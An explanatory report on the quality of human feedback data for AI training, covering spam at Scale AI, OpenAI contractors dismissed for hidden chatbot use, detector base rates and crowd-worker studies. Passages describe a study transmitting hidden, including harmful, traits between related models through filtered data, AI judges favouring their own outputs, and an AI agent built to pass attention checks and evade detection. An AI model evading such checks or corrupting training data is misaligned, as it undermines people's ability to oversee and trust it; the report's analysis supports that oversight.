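Much of the evidence fits this reply. Companies write memos about spam when they are looking for it, so a vendor with no checks would have left fewer of them. Scale could also have paid a rater for a task and later discarded the work, so payment does not prove that Google received it. The former rater could see what people submitted but probably not what Google received. Even the queue manager, who approved work, may not have known about any later checks.

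However, the spokesperson's statement contains no figures, so it does not show whether the safeguards were sufficient. If the queue manager is right that reviewers could not keep up, later checks had to catch all the spam they missed. The share of delivered tasks that were spam depends on how much spam came in and how much of it the checks caught. The table shows this share for some hypothetical cases, assuming that the checks never reject a sound task.

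| Share of spam that the checks catch | Spam in the delivered data if 20% of submissions are spam | Spam in the delivered data if 50% of submissions are spam |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Scale and its former workers could thus both be largely right. In these examples, the checks remove four-fifths of the spam, but between 5% and 17% of the delivered data is still bad. A sudden influx of spammers increases the amount of spam and leaves reviewers less time for each task. The remaining spam is also likely to be the most plausible kind, because reviewers will have removed the gibberish and approved the fluent chatbot text. Training on it could push a model in a consistent direction.

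Scale and Google should have records that would settle much of this. For each rater it removed for spam, Scale could count how many of their tasks it had already delivered and check whether it recalled them. Google could disclose how many delivered tasks it rejected. The most direct test would be for experts with verified degrees to regrade a random sample of the delivered work alongside a sample from another vendor, without knowing which vendor each task came from.

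Scale may also have scores from golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed secretly into ordinary work. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* describes how the company got trusted raters to create such tasks when it supplied OpenAI with about 5,000 preference labels an hour for GPT-2, an early language model. So Scale knew the method long before Bulba Experts began. If it used golden questions there, comparing scores from before and after the spammers arrived would help show how they affected accuracy.

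### Why customers left in 2025

Google planned to cut ties with Scale in June 2025, but the timing suggests a reason other than spam. That month, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Clients often gave Scale proprietary data and prototypes, and five sources cited by Ada Derana said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research plans. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave. Scale told Perrigo that its commitment to protecting customer data had not changed, and accused smaller competitors of promoting false claims for their own gain.

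Google's spending also suggests that it still found the data useful. It paid Scale about $150 million in 2024 and, before the Meta deal, had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Google would be unlikely to plan such an increase if it believed it had bought a year of gibberish. But by June 2025 it had been trying to diversify its suppliers for more than a year, so it started either before the spam documents end or shortly afterwards. It may have been dissatisfied with the quality, or it may have wanted to avoid depending on one vendor, as large buyers ordinarily do.

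Among the large labs, OpenAI came closest to complaining publicly about what Scale supplied. A spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, that OpenAI had started to wind down the work before Meta invested. The spokesperson said OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide. The statement does not allege spam. Days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that the company would keep working with Scale, so it is harder to tell how settled the decision was. Scale declined to comment.

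Robert Sun, a founding engineer at the warehouse robot maker Dexterity, told The Information that the company was not impressed by Scale's labels, and that they seemed almost AI-generated. Dexterity switched vendors after a couple of years. But it was buying labels for objects in images, so its experience is weak evidence about Scale's chatbot feedback.

Most of the other criticism comes from competitors. *Feeding the machine* reports that the heads of Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake all say Scale had quality problems before Meta invested. Each stands to gain customers if buyers believe this. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, does have first-hand experience of working with Scale. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers, which made Mercor a subcontractor to Scale. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody decided to cut out Scale as the middleman.

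Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, claiming that it had poached an employee who stole clients while leaving. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha told Axios that the company had no interest in Scale's trade secrets (*Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). Business Insider reports that when Foody accused Scale of losing its focus on quality, Scale answered that its "data quality metrics are at record highs". Even if this was true in 2025, quality could still have been poor in 2023.

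Some customers soon returned. In September 2025, Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This fits the view that fear of Meta had driven most of them away, since a lab with that worry could return with less sensitive projects, but it would also fit an improvement in Scale's data. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta's $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) cites a source who said that Meta had agreed to buy at least $500 million of data a year from Scale for five years. This is weak evidence of the data's quality because the purchase was part of Meta's investment in the company.

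The loss of business may also have affected who does the work. Raters described pay cuts, unpaid onboarding and less work after the deal, and many left, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Raters with genuine degrees could probably find work with another vendor most easily.

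## Contractors removed from OpenAI projects for using AI, 2026

On some OpenAI projects in 2026, using AI was the surest way to lose the job, according to a contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The article, from the technology news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews. It is good evidence that vendors removed raters for hidden chatbot use, but it doesn't report how many they removed or how much AI-written work reached OpenAI. It also links the practice to "model collapse", but doesn't provide enough support for that claim.

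### What the contractors reported

Some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. Cox interviewed three people who did work for OpenAI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor saw colleagues use it "all the time" and said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught.

"Tons" could mean fifty people or a thousand. Contractors are also more likely to hear about colleagues who were caught using AI than about those who weren't caught, so even a precise count of removals would not show how common AI use was. OpenAI declined to comment.

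One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said the work brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society.

Two of the three worked for Mercor. Its spokesperson said its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs" (large language models) to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes an expert once it confirms they used AI for a task. The statement does not specify what counts as confirmation, or whether Mercor withdraws the person's earlier work. That earlier work matters more for data quality than the dismissal does. If Mercor catches someone on their hundredth task and keeps the other 99, removing that person protects only future deliveries.

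A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. Random choices add no information about which answer is better, while a rater who always picks the worse answer cancels out the work of a careful colleague. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others rated the same kind of material. Controlled experiments suggest when such doubts are justified. Reviewers who look for signs of AI use would miss this rater. Golden questions would probably catch someone who picked the worst answer every time, but someone who did so only sometimes could be mistaken for a careless rater.

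### Project Lily

A week earlier, Cox (2026) had described one of OpenAI's projects in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The guidelines ask for answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop presenting itself as a person.

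Some of these contractors came through another intermediary. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) says that the recruiter Crossing Hurdles has looked for people to do this work, and that some assignments reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

A chatbot can easily write the summary and the critique, and it can also produce a rating. But a rater who asks ChatGPT whether one of its own answers is sycophantic may get an unreliable rating, because a model that treats flattery as warmth when it writes may do the same when it grades. OpenAI would then receive a reassuring score that it believed came from an independent person.

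A contractor who pasted a task into another company's chatbot would also create a privacy risk by sending user data outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI removes usernames and filters conversations for personal information, but it acknowledges that the filter can miss details. Some tasks also come with a summary of the user's past ChatGPT activity, which can include where they live. Neither of Cox's articles reports that contractors exposed user data this way, or connects the removals to Project Lily in particular.

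### Monitoring, time limits and "the client"

The best account of why Mercor's raters might use a chatbot is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One of them, a content marketer the article calls Katya, answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles that led to Mercor. An AI system interviewed her. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

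The software, Insightful, timed another worker, Chris, to the second and tracked everything he did on his computer. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Mercor could dock his pay for time that the software classed as "unproductive". Data companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

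But the monitored workers also faced deadlines that made AI more attractive. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. One retail expert's job was to write requests that an AI model would fail to fulfil. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

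Her employer could hardly have caught her by looking at her writing style or her screen. She still chose the topic and knew the trade, so it is hard to say how much of the finished task was hers. The ban treats her the same as someone who pastes the instructions into an AI tool and submits whatever comes back. A simple ban is easier to enforce than one that distinguishes degrees of AI use, and a lab that pays for human expertise can reasonably insist on it. But the two kinds of use probably differ a good deal in how much they harm the data.

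Some of the pressure comes from the way labs buy data. A lab orders a batch, tests how it affects the model, and returns with slightly different instructions. If the revised task takes longer, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. The lab may never see this happen.

The raters know little about the lab. Managers called it only "the client", and Katya did not learn whose model she was training or what the project was for. Workers are not allowed to name the client even if they find out. They are so afraid of breaking confidentiality that they invent extra code names for projects that already have one. Like Google's raters, they can do little about an impossible deadline except complain to the vendor. Mercor told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people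 who expected a full-time job.

### The reviewers' rules

Mercor and other vendors cannot rely on monitoring alone, so reviewers also check the work for signs of AI. An internal document that Cox obtained bars reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". A few years earlier, Scale had suggested ZeroGPT, another detector, to its supervisors.

Reviewers may not use AI for their own work either. The ban includes the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, even for comments. If a contractor submitted a chatbot's work and the reviewer used a chatbot to judge it, the lab would pay both people and get no human judgment.

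The warning signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes) and work finished very quickly. The document tells reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell the rater why they suspect AI use, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

Experimental evidence supports trusting people over software to detect AI-generated text, at least when those people have the right experience. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked five such people to classify 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. However, a critique in a rating task may be only two sentences long, which gives a reviewer far less to judge than an article does. A single reviewer also has no majority vote to correct their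 mistakes. If the task requires only a click, the main clue left is how quickly the contractor completed it.

Reviewers also may not find out when they are wrong. One contractor said that when people post an example in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", the answer is usually yes. But the people who answer do not know who wrote the text, so their agreement may just teach everyone to be suspicious of the same things.

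### Why a flag is weak evidence

Even a fairly accurate check for chatbot use will wrongly flag many honest raters if most of the work is honest. Suppose chatbots wrote 10% of a project's 10,000 tasks, and a check catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 800 of the 1,000 chatbot-written tasks and 450 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 36% of its 1,250 flags are wrong.

If chatbots wrote only 2% of the tasks, the same check would be right about a quarter of the time.

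| | 10% chatbot-written | 2% chatbot-written |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-written tasks flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Human tasks wrongly flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |
| Chatbot-written share of the tasks left after dropping all flagged ones | 2.3% | 0.4% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for OpenAI's projects. But the table shows why a flag can be useful for cleaning data and still be a poor reason to dismiss someone. In the first case, dropping every flagged task cuts the chatbot-written share from 10% to 2.3% but loses one human-written task in twenty. A lab might gladly accept that, but a vendor that dismissed people on the same evidence would be wrong more than a third of the time.

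An honest rater's chance of being falsely flagged at least once also grows with each task, reaching 40% after ten tasks if the errors are independent. If a vendor dismissed people after a single flag, thousands of honest raters on a large project could lose their jobs within days.

This is why the instruction to judge the overall pattern makes sense. If a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, flags the same task, the chance that a chatbot wrote it rises from 64% to 97% in the first case and from 25% to 84% in the second. These increases depend on the checks being independent. Repeated words and a formal tone are hardly separate clues if both come from the way a person learned to write English. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven detectors wrongly classed more than half of a set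 of essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Detectors have changed since then, and human reviewers may not share their bias. But when a rater's style causes an error, repeated flags on that rater's work may all reflect the same error.

### Honest raters and secret criteria

Speed is an especially unreliable sign of AI use at a company that removes people for being slow. Chris told Dzieza that he switched off Insightful while he read instructions, and that when he exceeded the target time, he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. His recorded time was therefore shorter than the time he actually worked, and a reviewer who saw only the record could wrongly conclude that he had used a chatbot.

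Keeping the criteria secret makes such mistakes hard to correct. Chris cannot explain his speed if he does not know that it aroused suspicion. A rater who has always used em dashes will not know to offer older writing as evidence. Dzieza found that some workers on Surge AI's platform receive no explanation. They call it "the dash of death" when they log in and find no tasks on their dashboard.

Vendors have a reason to keep the signs of chatbot use secret, as the retail expert's request for a more human-sounding text shows. If Mercor told suspected contractors which phrases had given them away, they would leave those phrases out of their next chatbot-written work. The benefit of secrecy probably shrinks with time, though, because many people already associate em dashes and stock phrases with chatbots, and Cox's article made the reviewers' list public. The people most likely to learn the signs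 are those trying to hide them, since honest raters have no reason to look them up.

A vendor could keep its list secret and still let raters defend themselves. It could ask a suspected rater to explain an answer in a short call or do a similar task under observation. It could also have a second reviewer, unaware of the first one's suspicion, examine a sample of the rater's work. These steps cost money, which a vendor with many applicants saves by replacing the rater. But removing good raters by mistake also harms the data, particularly if their replacements are less experienced or more willing to cheat.

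### When a chatbot judges its own kind

The effect of hidden chatbot use on the model being trained depends on the rater's task. When a rater compares two answers, a model has usually written both, so the chatbot adds only the label. When a rater is asked to write an ideal answer or a rubric, the chatbot's own text enters the training data.

A chatbot's labels can be good, and labs openly use them because they are so cheap. A lab that pays a rater for a label the rater got from a chatbot has overpaid, but the larger problem is that the lab may treat the label as an independent check on its models when it was produced by another model.

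That opinion can be biased towards the model's own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher, even when people considered the summaries equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger, which suggests that recognition helps to cause it.

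Those models are now old, and more recent work complicates the finding, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Better models were also better judges, and much of their apparent favouritism was justified. But when a strong model's answer was wrong, it was more likely than a weak model to prefer that answer anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

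On an OpenAI project, both answers may come from models closely related to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT might still favour whichever sounds more like its usual style. Suppose two answers are equally good and only one is in that style. Human raters choose it half the time, while ChatGPT chooses it 80% of the time. If 10% of the labels secretly come from ChatGPT, the familiar style wins 53% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a lead of only 0.12 points, but style is easy to change, so reinforcement learning can gain those 0.12 points on almost every prompt. The new chatbot would keep the old one's stylistic habits even though human raters did not prefer them.

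### Traits that pass between related models

If a rater submits text from a chatbot, the text might pass on more than a visible style to the model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained another copy of the same original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers transmitted harmful tendencies in a similar way.

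The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not have the same starting parameters, because the trait depended on those shared parameters rather than on the meaning of the numbers. Two copies of one model have the same internal layout, so when the second learns to imitate the first on any material, its parameters shift towards those of the first, including the ones that produce the preference for owls. Imitation does not have this side effect in a model with a different layout.

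Because of this condition, it matters which chatbot a contractor uses. A rater who pasted ChatGPT's reasoning into work for Google's Bard was unlikely to transmit hidden traits in this way, because the two companies' models had different bases. An OpenAI contractor who uses ChatGPT could meet the condition if OpenAI is training a model from the same base as the model behind ChatGPT. But OpenAI's contractors presumably use several chatbots, and OpenAI may have switched to a new base.

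The experiment also trained the second model entirely on the first one's output, whereas feedback data would mix chatbot text from cheating raters with other people's work. A fault that OpenAI is trying to remove, such as sycophancy, is a more realistic concern than a hidden preference for owls, and it could return through text that looks harmless. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the owl experiment does not show how much chatbot text it would take.

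### Is this model collapse?

Cox writes that some AI models already show signs of model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse and worse. International Business Times notes that the account of the removals does not prove this has happened at OpenAI. The experiments behind the term also used conditions very different from those of a rating project.

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Unusual material disappeared first, because each model was less likely to reproduce it. Later models also introduced errors, which became part of the next models' training data. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt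 about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by keeping all the earlier data and adding each generation's output to it. Performance no longer deteriorated from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a mostly theoretical paper, is less reassuring. It shows that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. This is much milder than a model producing gibberish, but it means a company can pay for more data without getting a better model.

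Hidden chatbot use creates a loop in which contractors use today's ChatGPT to help train the next version, which next year's contractors may use in turn. But OpenAI can keep its human-written text from one version to the next, and many raters presumably still do their own work. In preference pairs, the answers are machine-written even when every rater is honest. The jackrabbit experiment gives little reason to expect a collapse unless human data is replaced wholesale.

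Cox's evidence for the claim is a link to 404 Media's story about a study of a different problem. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that 88% contained at least one of 11 words. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the words, which include "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara.

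This repetition resembles the loss of variety in model collapse, but Hamilton and Mimno trace it to preference data that all the current models have probably used. The words occur in that data but are uncommon in published literature and pretraining text. Even in the preference data, lighthouse stories are a small minority, so training seems to have turned a minor feature of the data into a dominant feature of the models' output.

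Although Hamilton and Mimno do not attribute the lighthouse stories to raters who cheated, their result is more relevant to hidden chatbot use than the collapse experiments are, because it concerns the same kind of data and does not require a long chain of model generations. If a small part of the preference data can make lighthouse keepers appear in story after story, a lab cannot assume that a small number of chatbot-made labels is harmless.

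## How many crowd workers use chatbots: the Mechanical Turk experiment and later studies

No vendor appears to have published an estimate of how much of its raters' work comes from chatbots. The closest evidence is from academics who hired crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks on open online platforms) and looked for signs of chatbot use. Their estimates range from under 1% to 84%, depending largely on the platform, the task and what the researchers counted as use.

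### Forty-six summaries of medical research

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) describes a test run in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers asked workers to summarize the abstract of a medical paper, on a subject such as vaccination or breast cancer, in about 100 words. They paid $1 for each summary, which they estimated took four minutes to write. Forty-four workers wrote 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

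The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people retell it, so the team already had 128 summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write another 320 from the same instructions. They used both sets to train a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a chatbot wrote a summary. Ready-made detectors were not good enough; GPTZero, for example, caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The team's classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries left out of its training data, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were left out as well.

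The estimate of 33–46% comes from using two probability thresholds. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being written by a chatbot, and 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. The sample was small, so both estimates are uncertain, and their 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

The team checked the classifier against a log of what workers typed, copied and pasted on the task page. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier correctly classified all five as human. This is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of human work would still get all five right about a third of the time. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract itself. Stronger evidence came from 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract.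 The classifier attributed ten of them to a chatbot, even with the stricter cut-off.

### Why the figure does not apply to feedback vendors

The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. A worker could paste the instructions and the abstract into ChatGPT, paste the result back and move on to the next one-dollar task. In the instructions, the researchers warned of some manual checks but did not mention chatbots. A rater who writes model answers or rubrics faces a similar temptation. A preference label takes a single click, so a chatbot saves the rater only the reading and thinking, though that may be most of the work.

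Mechanical Turk was also open to almost anyone, while vendors such as Mercor screen and monitor their raters. Screening and monitoring probably reduce chatbot use, but shrinking time limits may increase it, and nobody has measured the net effect.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on July 30, 2026 (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*), and shut it permanently two months later (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*). The 2023 estimate is therefore a historical record of one task on one platform, and it can't be taken as the current rate at Scale AI or Mercor.

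### Requests and obstacles

The same three researchers and three colleagues soon repeated the task on Prolific, a platform used mainly for academic studies. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), they estimated that 33–35% of 161 workers had used a chatbot. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, combining three kinds of instruction with three kinds of page. Workers got no request about chatbots, an indirect request to summarise "in your own words", or a direct request not to use one. The page was ordinary, showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying, or blocked copying and pasting.

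Estimated chatbot use fell from 27.6% on the ordinary page with no request to 15.9% with a direct request and an image. The indirect request lowered use by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. A lab that wants human work should therefore ask for it directly, though roughly one worker in six still used a chatbot despite the direct request and the obstacle posed by the image.

Workers left much of their chatbot use unreported. Thirty-one people revealed it by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 people who left no such traces admitted using a chatbot.

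Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they became wary of copying its wording. And when a page blocks pasting, researchers lose one of the best signs of chatbot use.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried similar measures in a short survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. On Prolific, a direct request reduced the number of suspected chatbot users from four in 50 to none, a difference too small to rule out chance. When they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell from 84% to 27.5% (a lower bound), but 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as a bare "yes" or "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About one in seven sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had disabled the script that recorded it.

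The obstacle seems to have replaced some fluent chatbot text with obvious junk. A buyer might still consider this an improvement, since junk is much easier to find and discard than chatbot text.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Xu and Malkin's comparison of Prolific and Mechanical Turk is the clearest evidence that crowd workers have no single rate of chatbot use. They gave the same survey to about 50 people on each platform and required the same approval record. They classed participants as suspected AI users if they both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Organised fraud may explain some of the gap, because 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

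Surveys that ask people on Prolific about their chatbot use produce higher figures. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. This figure includes everyone who does so at least some of the time, so it can be far higher than the share of answers that involve a chatbot. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article about the same work, reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used such tools sometimes and fewer than a tenth did so very often.

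Participants most often used chatbots for help expressing their thoughts, but many also used them when the instructions were unclear. If raters do the same, a lab may be encouraging the chatbot use it forbids when its guidelines reach raters through several firms and raters can't easily ask questions.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) used a looser measure in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* and found an even higher figure. In their Prolific pilot study, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some were surely doing something innocent, such as looking up a word, so 45% is better read as an upper limit on chatbot use by copy and paste.

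### Software that takes the whole survey

An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, can do an entire task, while a person who asks ChatGPT for help still reads at least some of it. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that assumed an age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers and typed one key at a time with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless people, so those checks are poor protection against a capable agent. Westwood tested what an agent could do, and acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure of how often people used one.

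In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) press this point by distinguishing people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person hands them the link, and agents that run platform accounts by themselves. An agent of the last kind would have to pass identity checks and build a believable work history, and Westwood did not test whether one could. The distinction is sound, but two of the critics have ties to Prolific, a company with an interest in the answer. Gordon works there, and Rothschild used to advise it. Both also co-wrote *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*.

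Gordon also led a study, funded by Prolific, that found few agents in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were worse than what real chatbots produce, so Gordon suspects they came from older, cruder bots. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool.

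In an independent check in October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and almost no humans. One used text that is invisible to people but readable by software, and another checked for unnatural typing. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate.

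An expert who knew every test built an agent that escaped detection, but the agent cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. If the agent's costs were similar on a feedback task that pays $50 an hour, they would deter few people from cheating. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who only use a chatbot to improve their own answers, which is the kind of use contractors on OpenAI's projects described.

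| Study | Platform and year | What counted as use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Classifier attributes the summary to a chatbot | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, 2023 | Same method, no request or obstacle | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, 2024 | Person reports some use for open questions | 34% |
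| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admission | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Seven platforms, published 2026 | Fails at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6–41% |

The Prolific figures come from different tasks and use different definitions, so the apparent steep fall after 2024 does not show a trend.

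### What researchers notice, and what they do about it

Most researchers who buy crowd work have no classifier built to detect chatbot text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Many of the 100 did work close to human feedback, since 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Forty-four had seen chatbot use in their data, but this doesn't directly measure the share of workers who use chatbots. The figure may be too high because people who worry about the problem were more likely to reply. It may also be too low because some of the other 56 may not have noticed chatbot use, as researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%).

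The 44 relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and 19 mentioned text that was too fluent or generic. Fourteen noticed that several workers had submitted very similar answers. Leftover formatting marks were another common clue. Only five used automatic detectors, and nine heard from the workers themselves.

The 44 could name more than one sign, and 28 of them cited unusually fast work. Studies disagree on whether chatbot users work faster. In the Prolific summary task, people who admitted chatbot use took 22% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although that difference could be due to chance. A buyer who screens only for speed would wrongly flag some honest raters and probably miss many chatbot users.

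Researchers also disagreed about what to do with suspect data. Of the 44, 25 excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis, and six included it with no special treatment (they could choose more than one answer). Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action. Labeling suspect answers instead of deleting them lets a researcher run the analysis with and without them and see whether the result changes. A lab could make the same comparison with a reward model.

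Nine of the 155 respondents said that they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

### Better summaries, but more alike

A chatbot's text can be good on its own but make a collection of texts worse. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the summaries that the classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others. In the 2019 study, summaries that kept more of these terms tended to get higher human ratings. But the chatbot summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human ones. They are therefore better for a buyer who wants one accurate summary but worse for one who wants to know how different people summarise.

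Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern when they asked how drone operators should handle people's data. A typical suspected chatbot answer covered four themes and a typical human answer only one, yet the suspected chatbot answers resembled one another more closely. Requests for data to be deleted were nearly three times as common in the human answers. However, about 41 of the 46 suspected chatbot users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so some of these differences may be due to differences between the platforms' workers.

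Zhang, Xu and Alvero avoided that problem by comparing language models' answers with those people wrote for three studies before ChatGPT's release. The models' answers were again more uniform, and also more positive, especially about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A lab that pays to learn how people react to a sensitive answer needs reactions from hostile people too, even though it would not want its chatbot to imitate their language.

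### The case for machine labels

If machine labels are as good as human ones, a buyer might not care who made them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) offers strong evidence that machine labels are as good. Its three authors, doctoral students with training in political science, drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies that had sorted texts into categories. They and thirteen language models then answered the same yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned fiscal policy.

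They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average alpha among humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that people disagreed about. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear texts or rules rather than from faults specific to the models.

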